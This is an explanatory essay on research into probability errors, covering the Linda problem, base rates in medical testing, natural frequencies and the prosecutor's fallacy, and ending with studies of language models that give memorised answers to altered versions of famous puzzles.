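| Change to the problem | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank teller" becomes "bank teller whether or not" she is a feminist | 82% | 57% | 70% |
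| Participants choose a $10 bet instead of the more probable statement | 85% | 56% | 66% |
| Participants first rate how typical Linda is of each group | 88% | 59% | 67% |
| Linda is one of 200 similar women, but the question is still about "probability" | 88% | 67% | 76% |
| Participants estimate how many of the 200 women belong to each group | 88% | 13% | 15% |

Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, compared ranking with estimating and mentioned 100 women like Linda in every version. In their first experiment, 88% of students broke the conjunction rule when they ranked probabilities, 56% when they estimated probabilities, and 57% when they estimated counts. Estimating counts therefore had no advantage over estimating probabilities when every student had a group of women to think about. In a second experiment, students filled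 in both numbers in "__ out of __" and the advantage returned, with error rates of 33% for counts and 71% for estimated probabilities. Together, these results don't settle whether the word "probability" causes the errors.

A better test avoids the word "probable" by asking people to rank groups by size. *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, 2008) describes such a test by Steven Sloman and colleagues. About 70% of participants broke the rule when they ranked the groups, compared with 33% when they estimated their sizes. People usually rank separate things, such as countries in a medal table, so the participants who ranked the groups may have taken "bank tellers" to exclude the feminist ones.

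Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson asked people which group was the largest among 100 Scandinavians: those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, or those with blond hair who do not have blue eyes. Because the third option was on the list, people could hardly have read "blond hair" as "blond hair but not blue eyes". Even so, 46% chose blond hair and blue eyes. When Hertwig and colleagues asked 76 German speakers to estimate the size of each group, only 17% gave a larger number for blond hair and blue eyes than for blond hair. Estimating clearly helps, but the everyday meaning of "probable" can't explain the errors people made when choosing the largest group.

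### What "and" adds

"And" is ambiguous too. If you invite friends and colleagues to a party, you invite everyone who is either, not only the colleagues who are also friends. A participant who reads "bank tellers and feminists" this way can correctly give a larger number for that group than for bank tellers alone.

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about how often this happens, and agreed to run experiments together with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, gave each participant only one of the critical groups, so nobody could compare the groups, and asked how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to it. Hertwig expected the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to rule out the party-guest reading and remove the effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain. In some experiments participants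 also estimated the number of women in unrelated groups, such as high school teachers.

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the version without unrelated groups. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 1,032 participants. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 women.

| Group | 2001, with one unrelated group | 2001, with none | 2001, with five | 2021, with none |
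|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In 2001 the clearer phrase removed the effect only when participants saw no other groups, a result neither side had predicted. Kahneman suggested that comparing several groups encourages people to judge by resemblance, whereas a single phrase makes them attend to its wording. Hertwig replied that the unrelated groups had lowered the estimates for bank tellers and left those for feminist bank tellers about the same. The much larger 2021 study favors Kahneman on the phrase itself, since "and are" produced the same estimates as "and" in the conditions where Hertwig's prediction had succeeded.

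That study also found a case where the effect did not appear. For James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists, participants estimated that 18 in 100 people fitting his description were Republicans and 15 were Republicans who were also artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James's description fits an artist less well than Linda's fits a feminist. FORRT's replication atlas records the outcome as "mixed".

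Hertwig and colleagues had meanwhile asked people how they read "and". After estimating the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", 59 participants shaded the group they had in mind on a diagram of two overlapping circles. A quarter shaded both circles completely and estimated 59 women in 100 on average. The others shaded the overlap and estimated 10 on average, not reliably different from the 7 that another group gave for bank tellers. The ambiguity of "and" explains essentially the whole effect in this experiment, but it can't explain the 2021 result unless many people also read "and are" as including everyone in either group.

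"And" can also suggest a cause. Hertwig and colleagues asked 80 students in Berlin whether it was more probable that smoking among German adolescents would fall by at least 15%, or that the tobacco tax would rise and smoking would fall by that much. The longer statement was chosen by 64 students, 35 of whom said that "and then", "and therefore" or an explicit mention of a cause best expressed how they had understood it. These 35 may have been judging the conditional probability that smoking falls if the tax rises, which can be higher than the probability that smoking falls. Yet of the 43 students who said the plain "and" best described what they had understood, 29 also chose the longer statement.

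### Confidence and bets

Gigerenzer also questions whether the conjunction rule applies to Linda at all, because some statisticians define probability only for repeated events, and Linda is one person. Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, replies that we can ask how confident someone is that Linda is a bank teller, and that this confidence should also obey the rule.

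One argument that confidence should follow the conjunction rule uses bets. Suppose someone will pay 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and will sell for 10 cents a ticket worth $1 if she is a bank teller. After both trades, they are down 10 cents. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the $1 they collect covers the $1 they owe. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, they lose another $1. If she isn't a bank teller, neither ticket pays. They lose at least 10 cents in every case. This is a good reason for confidence to follow the rule, but it doesn't show that the participants were reporting their confidence when they ranked the statements.

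Real bets come closer to showing that. When Tversky and Kahneman asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56% of 60 students chose the feminist bank teller. They also asked people to choose a sequence of colours, offering $25 if it appeared on successive rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, rolled 20 times. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, and the question didn't use the words "probable" or "and", but 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one.

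Hertwig and Gigerenzer answer that players may have thought they were betting on the numbers of greens and reds, not their order. Getting two greens in six rolls is about twice as likely as getting one green in five. That reading doesn't fit the instructions well, since the players were told to choose a sequence. When 88 other students saw the argument that the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, 76% accepted it.

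Bonini, Tentori and Osherson let people divide money between a statement and longer statements that added a condition. A note explained that a bet on a longer statement paid only if both events happened. On average, 76% of people put some money on a longer statement, although the same money on the short one would have won in more cases. Hertwig and colleagues point out that the experiment had no group without the note, so it can't show how much the explanation helped.

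Charness, Karni and Levin, in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found that mild incentives lowered the error rate to well below what Tversky and Kahneman reported. The rate fell much more when people could consult one another, especially in groups of three. Charness and his colleagues doubt that the error matters much in real economic decisions.

Discussion could help under either account, because another person can point out a neglected rule as well as a neglected meaning. People's comments afterwards are better evidence of which account is right. Tversky and Kahneman discussed the symptom problems with 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, who had made the same error. If the physicians had taken "probable" to mean "plausible", they could have said so. A few mentioned "the nature of clinical experience", but they didn't defend their answers, and most seemed surprised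 and dismayed.

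## The positive medical test and the reversed conditional

The doctors who ranked a patient's symptoms had to judge how common each symptom was. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues gave staff and students at Harvard Medical School a problem that supplied the numbers. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. If you know nothing about a person's symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease, given a positive result?

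Cosmides and Tooby (1996) report in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all* that only 18% of respondents gave the answer statisticians usually accept, about 2%. The most common answer was 95%, which 45% gave.

### Fifty-one positive results

If 1,000 randomly chosen people take the test, on average one has the disease and 999 are healthy. The false positive rate, P(positive | healthy), is the share of healthy people who test positive. Here it is 5%, so about 50 of the 999 test positive. The sick person presumably does too, so about 51 people test positive and only one of them is sick. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore about 1/51, or just under 2%. The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the test, the odds of having the disease are 1:999. A positive result is 20 times as likely for a sick person (probability 1) as for a healthy one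 (probability 0.05), so the odds after a positive result are 20:999.

The word "presumably" stands in for a figure that the problem doesn't give, the share of cases that the test detects. The usual answer assumes that the test detects every case. If it detects only a share s, the probability that a person who tests positive has the disease is s/(s + 49.95), which is about 1.6% when s is 0.8 and 1% when s is 0.5. This probability is below 2% for every value of s, far from 95%.

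The calculation also assumes that the patient is a random member of the population, and this matters much more. Doctors mostly test people who already have symptoms, and the disease is more common among them. Even a doctor who knows nothing about the symptoms might suspect that somebody had a reason to order the test. If half of the people who take it are sick, the odds start at 1:1 and become 20:1 after a positive result, which is a probability of 95.2%. Gerd Gigerenzer and David Murray suggested in 1987 that the Harvard group might have reasoned like this. In that case, 95% would be a correct answer under a realistic assumption about who gets tested.

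### Reading the rate backwards

A solver can also reach 95% more simply, by taking "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are false. On that reading, 5% of the people who test positive are healthy and the other 95% are sick, so the solver doesn't need to know how common the disease is. The solver has replaced P(positive | healthy) with P(healthy | positive), a mistake known as reversing the conditional. The mistake is understandable here because, as Cosmides and Tooby point out, the patient wants to know P(healthy | positive), while the scientist who designs the test wants to know P(positive | healthy).

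On this reading, 95% would be the correct answer if the test wrongly flagged about one healthy person in 19,000, rather than the one in 20 given in the problem. Only one person in 1,000 is sick, so 95% of positive results can be genuine only if false positives are that rare.

With a false positive rate of 5%, solvers who reverse the conditional and solvers who start from even chances of disease both answer 95%. Cosmides and Tooby raised the rate to 40% to tell the two apart. Reversing the conditional then gives 60%. Starting from even chances gives 71%, because 100 sick people would produce 100 positive results and 100 healthy people would produce 40. The answer for a random member of the population is 0.25%. Of 25 Stanford students, 15 answered 60% and one answered 71%. Of 25 other students given the original problem, 14 had answered 95%.

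This is strong evidence that the students weren't starting from even chances, though the Harvard doctors, who had experience of real testing, may have been. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstood the term, because someone could also get 60% by subtracting the only percentage in the problem from 100 without thinking about what it means. The researchers then replaced the term with an explanation that the test always detects the disease and that 5% of healthy people test positive. Correct answers rose from 12% to 36%, and answers of about 95% fell from 56% to 32%. With 25 students in each group these figures are rough, but they suggest that the ambiguous term caused many of the 95% answers, though not all of them.

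Physicians make the same reversal when they interpret positive test results. In a problem that David Eddy used in 1982, 1% of women who have a routine mammogram have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. If a woman's mammogram is positive, the probability that she has cancer is 7.8%, but 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%. Their estimates are close to P(positive | cancer), which was given, not P(cancer | positive), which they were asked to estimate.

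### Counting patients

The mammogram problem looks easier when somebody has already counted the cases. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, and 10 of them had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 showed a symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 who were well. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only two of these numbers:

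8 / (8 + 95) = 7.8%.

A doctor who has the same information as percentages has to work out

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096).

The answers agree, but with percentages the doctor has to do several multiplications and remember that the disease is rare. The old physician doesn't need to remember this, because her counts already reflect it. She saw 95 healthy people with the symptom because she saw so many healthy people.

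Psychologists call her numbers natural frequencies because they come from following one group of people and dividing it into smaller groups. The statement "80 of every 100 women with cancer test positive, and so do about 10 of every 100 women without it" also uses counts, but they are not natural frequencies. It starts again from 100 for each group, which hides how much larger the group without cancer is.

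Gigerenzer and Hoffrage analysed several thousand solutions to problems of this kind. People with no training in statistics used a correct method for about 16% of the problems stated in percentages and up to 50% of those stated in natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) also gave physicians four diagnostic tasks in natural frequencies, and 46% of the answers were right.

The gains at Stanford were larger. Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the Harvard problem in counts, described a random sample of 1,000 Americans, and asked how many of the people who test positive have the disease, with the answer to be given as "__ out of __". Of 50 students, 76% answered correctly. When the researchers added the equivalent percentages in brackets, only 60% of another 50 did. In another version, students got a page with 100 squares, each standing for a person, and had to circle the people with the disease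 and fill in those who tested positive. Of these 25 students, 23 reached the right answer. Students who received the same page already filled in did no better than those who had only the text.

The rewritten problem differed from the original in several ways at once, so the researchers varied them separately. The table shows the share of correct answers by how they gave the information and what they asked for. Each group had 25 students, except that the 76% figure is based on 50.

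| Information in the problem | "What is the chance that a person has it?" | "How many people have it, out of how many?" |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 36% | 64% |
| Percentages, with a statement that a lottery chose the people | 40% | 60% |
| Counts from a random sample of 1,000 | 56% | 76% |

Much as in the Linda problem, asking for a count helps, even when the information is in percentages. Stating that the people were chosen by lottery made hardly any difference, which is further evidence that the students hadn't been worrying about how doctors select patients.

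Stanford students are not typical, however. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 studies, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that on average 4% of people solved such problems when they were stated in probabilities and 24% when they were stated in natural frequencies. Results varied widely between studies. In one, almost 90% of highly numerate university students solved a short problem about red and green apples, while in another, no midwife solved a problem about screening for Down syndrome, a subject that midwives discuss with patients. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave problems to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

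### Turning easy numbers into hard ones

Natural frequencies make Bayesian problems much easier, yet about three-quarters of people still fail to solve them. To find out why, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined people's written work. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in probabilities and one in natural frequencies, and asked them to show every calculation.

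In one of the frequency problems, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the 99,990 who are not addicted. The task is to find the proportion of people with needle marks who are addicted. Finding the answer, 10 out of 200 or 5%, only requires adding 10 and 190.

Yet the students converted the counts into probabilities in 49% of the frequency problems, and converted probabilities into counts in only 18% of the probability problems. For the heroin problem, the method they chose mattered far more than the format of the numbers they were given.

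| Numbers in the heroin problem | Students calculated with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |

The students chose their own method and varied widely in ability, so part of the gap may exist because better students saw that counts were easier. Weber and colleagues blame a habit acquired at school. German textbooks teach students to solve such problems with probabilities, sometimes even when the problem gives counts. The researchers compare this with a 1942 experiment by Abraham Luchins, in which people learned a roundabout way to measure out water with three jars. Most kept using it when a much simpler way was available, and many then failed a problem that only the simple way could solve. Some students may also believe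 that counting isn't proper mathematics, but the experiment did not test this.

These students understood that they had to find a proportion, and they already had nearly all of a formal model. By converting the counts, they replaced it with an equivalent but harder one.

### Right answers to other questions

Habits learned in mathematics classes can't explain every failure. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults in Britain and found that natural frequencies hardly helped until the sentences around them were rewritten.

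One of their problems concerns a scan of the skin at the back of a fetus's neck. Of every 10,000 pregnant women, 15 are carrying a child with Down syndrome, and 12 of these test positive. Of the other 9,985 women, 799 test positive. So 12 of the 811 women who test positive are carrying a child with Down syndrome. Across the seven experiments, between 1% and 4% of people solved the frequency problems when they were worded as in earlier studies, compared with between about 10% and 28% when the wording was clearer. The researchers attached each number to a named group, instead of using phrases like "such women", and introduced the 799 women as an addition to the 12. Introducing them this way comes close to telling readers what to add, so some of the improvement may come from a hint about the method as well as from easier reading.

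Many of the wrong answers were correct answers to a different question. In one experiment with 849 people, 181 answered 15 out of 10,000, which is how common the condition is before any test. Another 53 answered 12 out of 10,000, the share of all pregnant women who both carry a child with the condition and test positive. Others reversed the conditional and answered 12 out of 15, the share of affected pregnancies that the test detects. Cosmides and Tooby had suspected the same kind of confusion. Two of their students circled and filled in the 100 squares perfectly but still answered "1 out of 100", as if the question had been how many people are sick and test positive.

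Misreading the question is probably not the main cause of the errors, because a clearer question helped little. Sirota and colleagues asked explicitly how many women have a child with the condition "out of the women who got a positive result". Correct answers rose only from 2% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the information instead raised them to 11%, and rewording both raised them to 21%. The people who answered 15 out of 10,000 may simply have picked two numbers that the problem gave as a pair, without having a different question in mind.

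The same 849 people also received the calculation by itself, as "12 out of (12 + 799)", and 87% completed it, whereas only 10% had got the answer from the words. We would expect this gap if modelling is the hard part. But the calculation required only one addition, so the result doesn't show that they could have done the multiplications needed for a version in percentages.

There are other reasons why participants did worse in these experiments than at Stanford. The British participants did the task online and were paid as little as 30 pence in the shortest experiments. The numbers in the problem were also harder to work with, because the test missed some cases.

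### Why counts help

Researchers have proposed two explanations for the benefit of natural frequencies. The first, from Cosmides and Tooby and from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, is evolutionary. They argue that until recently people met probabilities only as events they could count, such as five successful hunts in the last 20 trips to a canyon. Unlike "a 25% chance", such a count shows how much experience lies behind it, is easy to update after another trip, and lets a hunter sort the trips again by season. People may therefore have evolved ways of reasoning with counts that don't work on percentages, just as a pocket calculator built for decimal numbers gives wrong answers when the numbers entered are binary.

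The rival account, known as nested sets, holds that counts help because they make it easy to see one group inside another. Tversky and Kahneman favoured this explanation for the Linda problem. In the medical problem, the sick people who test positive are part of the group of all people who test positive. On this account, counting is only one way to make that relation clear. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez found that statements about a single person's "chances" can help as much, if the numbers are nested in the same way.

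Sirota and colleagues found that 23% of people solved a clearly worded problem in natural frequencies, and only 4% solved it when the numbers were percentages of each separate group. Both accounts predict this result, so it can't decide between them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage claimed only that frequencies help when a person could collect them by counting cases as they come. Differences between people are more useful for comparing the accounts. If the mind processed counts automatically, skill should matter little, but it mattered a good deal in Chapman and Liu's study. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, also found that differences in how people think predict who solves the problems, which fits deliberate reasoning about groups better than an automatic process.

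Navarrete and Mandel (2016), in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, considered the debate out of date by the end of 2015. They describe wide agreement that natural frequencies work by making the nested groups clear, which helps people understand the problem and calculate the answer. They cite the review *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015) in support. Researchers still dispute whether evolution has anything to do with the effect.

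Counts do not always make a problem easier. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reports that when the question was about a sample of a different size from the one described, people did better if it asked for a probability rather than a count. A probability applies to a sample of any size, so it does not have to be scaled as a count does.

### What the 2% means

A solver who has calculated 2% still has to express it in words. It is correct to say that, of the randomly chosen people who test positive, about 2% have the disease, but wrong to say that the test is right 2% of the time. The test gives the right result to about 950 of 1,000 people, the sick person and some 949 of the healthy ones. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, even though 98% of its positive results are false, because the first figure describes everyone who takes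 the test and the second only those who test positive.

Applying a group's rate to a particular patient also requires choosing the group. Cosmides and Tooby adapt an example from Richard von Mises. Mrs X is 49, and her mother had breast cancer. Suppose that in a given year the disease strikes 4% of women between 35 and 50, 11% of women between 45 and 90, and 22% of women between 45 and 90 whose mothers had it. Mrs X belongs to all three groups, so even someone willing to give a single person a probability must decide which facts about her to include. Likewise, the 2% applies to a patient about whom only the positive result is known, and a doctor seeing the patient usually knows more.

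### The prosecutor's fallacy

Reversing the conditional in court can help convict someone. A forensic scientist compares the DNA in a stain from a crime with the defendant's and estimates how rare the shared profile is. If one man in a million has it, then P(match | innocent) is one in a million, where "innocent" means the defendant did not leave the stain. The prosecutor's fallacy is to present this figure as P(innocent | match).

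The English Court of Appeal dealt with the fallacy in 1996 in *R v Doheny and Adams*. At Alan Doheny's trial, a lawyer asked the scientist how likely it was that the stain came from anybody other than Doheny, and the scientist answered about 1 in 40 million. That was an estimate of how rare the profile was, not the probability the lawyer had asked for. The judges explained the mistake with an example in which one man in a million has the profile. The United Kingdom had roughly 26 million men who could have left the stain, so about 26 of them would have the profile. If the jury knows only that the defendant has the profile and was in the country, the chance that he left the stain is about 1 in 26.

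The calculation is the same as for the medical test, with larger numbers. Before the DNA evidence, the odds that the defendant left the stain are 1 to about 26 million. The match is a million times as likely if he left it as if he didn't, so the odds become 1 to about 26. Strictly, the probability is then about 1 in 27, because the man who left the stain is certain to match and about 26 others match by chance.

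The table shows what a witness could and couldn't correctly say about a defendant who matches a one-in-a-million profile.

| Sentence | Is it correct? |
|---|---|
| "A man who did not leave the stain has a one-in-a-million chance of matching it." | Yes, if he is not a relative of the man who did. |
| "We would expect about 26 men in the country to match." | Yes, as an average. The true number could easily be 20 or 32. |
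| "The match is a million times as likely if the defendant left the stain as if an unrelated man did." | Yes. This is the ratio of the likelihoods. |
| "There is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody else left the stain." | No. This reverses the conditional. |
| "The chance that the defendant is innocent of the crime is one in a million." | No. This also reverses it, and a man can leave a stain without committing the crime. |
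| "The chance that the defendant left the stain is about 1 in 27." | Only if nothing else distinguishes him from other men in the country. |
| "Since 26 other men would match, the DNA evidence is worthless." | No. It has excluded nearly all of the 26 million. |

Readers can easily mistake a correct sentence in the table for an incorrect one. The phrase "a man who did not leave the stain" states a condition, and one in a million is the chance of a match under that condition. The phrase "a one-in-a-million chance that somebody else left the stain" implicitly makes the match the condition instead.

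The last sentence in the table is the defence lawyer's version of the error, because it ignores the rest of the evidence. The judges noted that a defendant with a convincing alibi at the other end of England would be an unlikely culprit despite the match, while one whom other evidence placed near the scene would be in serious difficulty. Suppose that other evidence had narrowed the field to 1,000 men, all equally likely to have left the stain. The odds that the defendant left it would then be 1:999 before the DNA evidence and about 1,000:1 after it.

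The court quashed Doheny's conviction and upheld that of the other appellant, Gary Adams. It also said that scientists giving such evidence could explain how rare the profile is and, if they had the necessary data, how many people in the country were likely to share it. They should not give an opinion on how likely it was that the defendant had left the stain, because that depends on evidence outside their expertise. Once jurors know how many men are likely to share the profile, they can ask which of them the other evidence points to.

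Counting the expected matches also needs care when the profile is very rare. At Adams's trial, the scientist put the chance that the stain came from another man at less than 1 in 27 million. The man who left the stain matches whatever the profile's frequency is. If that frequency is 1 in 27 million, the expected number of matches among the other 26 million men in the country is about one. With no other evidence, the odds that the defendant left the stain would therefore be roughly even. Multiplying the frequency by the number of men in the country also gives about one expected match, but this doesn't show that the defendant is the only man who matches.

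## Altered versions of famous puzzles

To find out why so many people said that a positive test meant a 95% chance of disease, researchers had to change the numbers until each mistake led to a different answer. Famous puzzles allow a similar test. If somebody alters the rules so that the right answer changes, a solver who still gives the old answer has probably recognised the puzzle and missed the alteration. Most of this research tests language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from huge collections of text, which include these puzzles and their solutions.

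### The lost sheep

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) describes a game show in which three doors hide two sheep and a car. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden sheep" more than the car. The contestant can recognise it. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the two sheep apart. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens one of the others, chosen at random from those that hide a sheep. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep. Should the contestant stay or switch?

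The car and each of the two sheep are equally likely to be behind the contestant's door, so we only need the likelihood of the report in each of these three cases.

| Behind the contestant's door | Chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Number of such games in every six |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/2 | 1 |

If the contestant has the golden sheep, the host can show only the ordinary one. If the contestant has the car, the host can show either sheep. The host therefore shows the ordinary sheep in three games out of six, and in two of those the contestant already has the golden one, so staying wins with probability 2/3.

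In the standard game, switching wins with probability 1/(1+q), where q describes how the host chooses when he could open either of two doors. In this version, *staying* wins with probability 1/(1+q), where q is now the probability that the host shows the ordinary sheep when the contestant has picked the car. In both games the host has a choice only if the contestant has picked the car. The advice is reversed because the car is the prize in the standard game but not in this one.

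The host's ignorance matters too. A host who knew about the golden sheep and kept it hidden whenever he could would always show the ordinary sheep to a contestant who had picked the car. Then q would be 1, and staying and switching would be equally good.

Several language models answered "switch", which is right for a contestant who wants the car, because the car is behind the other closed door with probability 2/3.

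### Puzzles in disguise

The lost sheep was one of 20 counterintuitive problems in the study. Avena and colleagues also used 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook. They tested 16 configurations of models from eight companies, half with step-by-step reasoning before the answer and half without, and ran each problem four times. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. The best configuration on the counterintuitive problems, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 0.84.

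Many of the 20 problems are well-known puzzles retold with new characters. The Linda problem is retold about Hercules, one of four dogs, and asks whether he is more likely to be a bad dog or a bad but well-groomed one. In a variant of the medical test problem, a blindfolded man can tell red apples from green by touch and is right 85% of the time. He takes an apple from a basket of 54 red and 6 green ones and says it is green. The chance that he is right is 17/44, or about 39%.

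The researchers compared the models' performance on some of these disguised puzzles with their performance on the originals. The models solved the originals almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions, and configurations without step-by-step reasoning did worst. Since the disguise did not change the probabilities, at least part of the success on the originals must have come from recognising the puzzles.

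Avena and colleagues warn that some of the stronger models named the original puzzle despite the disguise. The researchers therefore treat the scores as relative indicators, not exact measures of reasoning.

The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 is harder to interpret, because the two sets of problems differ in more than how misleading they are. Several of the counterintuitive problems need long calculations. In one, two players look under 100 cups in different orders, and the solver must work out who is more likely to find two heads first.

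A few of the official answers in *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) also depend on how the problem is read. In one problem, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of them is a petunia. The official probability of two petunias is 1/2, which assumes that Bob glimpsed one of the two plants at random. As in Mr. Smith's puzzle, the event reading gives exactly 1/3.

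Another problem is based on the puzzle of the boy born on a Tuesday. A man receives two coins from a till that holds three new coins and nine old ones, and drops them. Somebody says that at least one new coin has landed showing heads. The official probability that both show heads is 10/21, which follows from the event reading. If the speaker had picked one of the coins at random and described it, the answer would be 1/2. Each official answer suits its own wording fairly well, but a model that applied the same reading to both problems would lose marks on one.

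The altered two envelopes puzzle has a similar difficulty. Alice opens an envelope and finds 8 million. In the official solution, the expected value of the other envelope is about 8.06 million, so swapping gains a little on average. That calculation treats every amount as a whole number of millions. If the amounts can be any whole number of currency units, as the wording allows, the expected value is about 7.93 million and swapping loses a little on average.

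These three problems can't explain the whole gap of 0.37. They make up 15% of the set, so scoring zero on them would lower a model's score by only 0.15.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) kept the wording of 97 well-known puzzles almost unchanged but removed the difficulty. In one puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on. In the altered version only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers are left open. A Gemini model from Google gave the original answer, 10, to both.

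The altered Linda problem repeats the original description and adds the sentence "She is active in the feminist movement." The solver must say which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. The second is certain because the description states it. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, chose the bank teller. Its reply explained the conjunction rule correctly but described the options from the classic version instead of the altered ones. The rule doesn't apply to the altered options, because neither group, bank tellers or active feminists, contains the other.

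All ten models did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without extended reasoning, fell from 75% to 20%. o1 fell from 87% to 60%, and the newer o3 fell from 88% to 74%. Human judges who read o1's solutions found that 22 of the 97 were wrong and followed the solution of the original puzzle almost exactly.

The people who wrote the trivial versions had instructions to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try a different edit if the models didn't. The scores therefore show that such failures were easy to find in the models of the time, but a randomly chosen edit would probably have caused fewer of them.

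To test whether the models could solve these easy problems at all, the researchers moved 64 of the trivial versions to new settings and kept the logic the same. For example, chameleons that change colour when they meet became football fans who change teams. The table gives the percentage of these 64 problems that each model solved.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version, nearly the same words | Trivial version, new setting |
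|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better in the new setting, so resemblance to a famous puzzle seems to have caused some of the errors. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new settings, because the researchers used models to write them and kept a version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. Resemblance also explains less than the overall scores suggest. On these 64 problems, o3 did about as well on the trivial versions as on the originals, and o1 still missed 41% of the trivial problems in settings unrelated to the famous puzzles.

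In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a different answer from the original. Leading models solved the originals almost perfectly. On the variants, o3 scored highest at 60%, and GPT-4o scored 30%.

One of the originals is a puzzle about three ants, one at each corner of a triangle. Each picks a direction at random and starts walking along the edge. They avoid a head-on collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight equally likely cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none can collide, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

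One reply explained that it took the phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction". Many human readers would probably interpret it the same way, since "randomly pick the clockwise direction" looks like a misprint. A wrong answer to this variant could therefore come from memory of the original puzzle or from deliberately correcting the wording.

### Recognition in place of modelling

A solver who answers from recognition skips the modelling step and uses a model built for another story. This resembles the substitution that Kahneman and Frederick proposed for the Linda problem, except that the solver substitutes a familiar question, which need not be easier. The altered Linda problem, for example, is far easier than the question that o1 answered instead.

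The most direct evidence comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which collected 30 riddles that depend on a trick and changed a few words in each to remove it. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so "Sunday" can just mean the day. Nine models, run without extended reasoning, averaged 85% on the originals and 51% on the altered versions.

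The researchers also measured how well each model remembered each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking it to complete the rest exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. General weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores, so this pattern suggests that remembering the original led models to fail the altered version.

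However, a model that remembers a riddle doesn't necessarily give the old answer when the riddle is altered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but on the altered versions Claude scored 35% and Gemini scored 86%.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the errors are reasonable because nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this particular riddle had one. The objection carries some weight, since it resembles Devlin's point that experienced readers interpret puzzles by a code. It is weaker for the altered Linda problem and the lost sheep, where the text gives every fact the solver needs and contains nothing that looks like a mistake.

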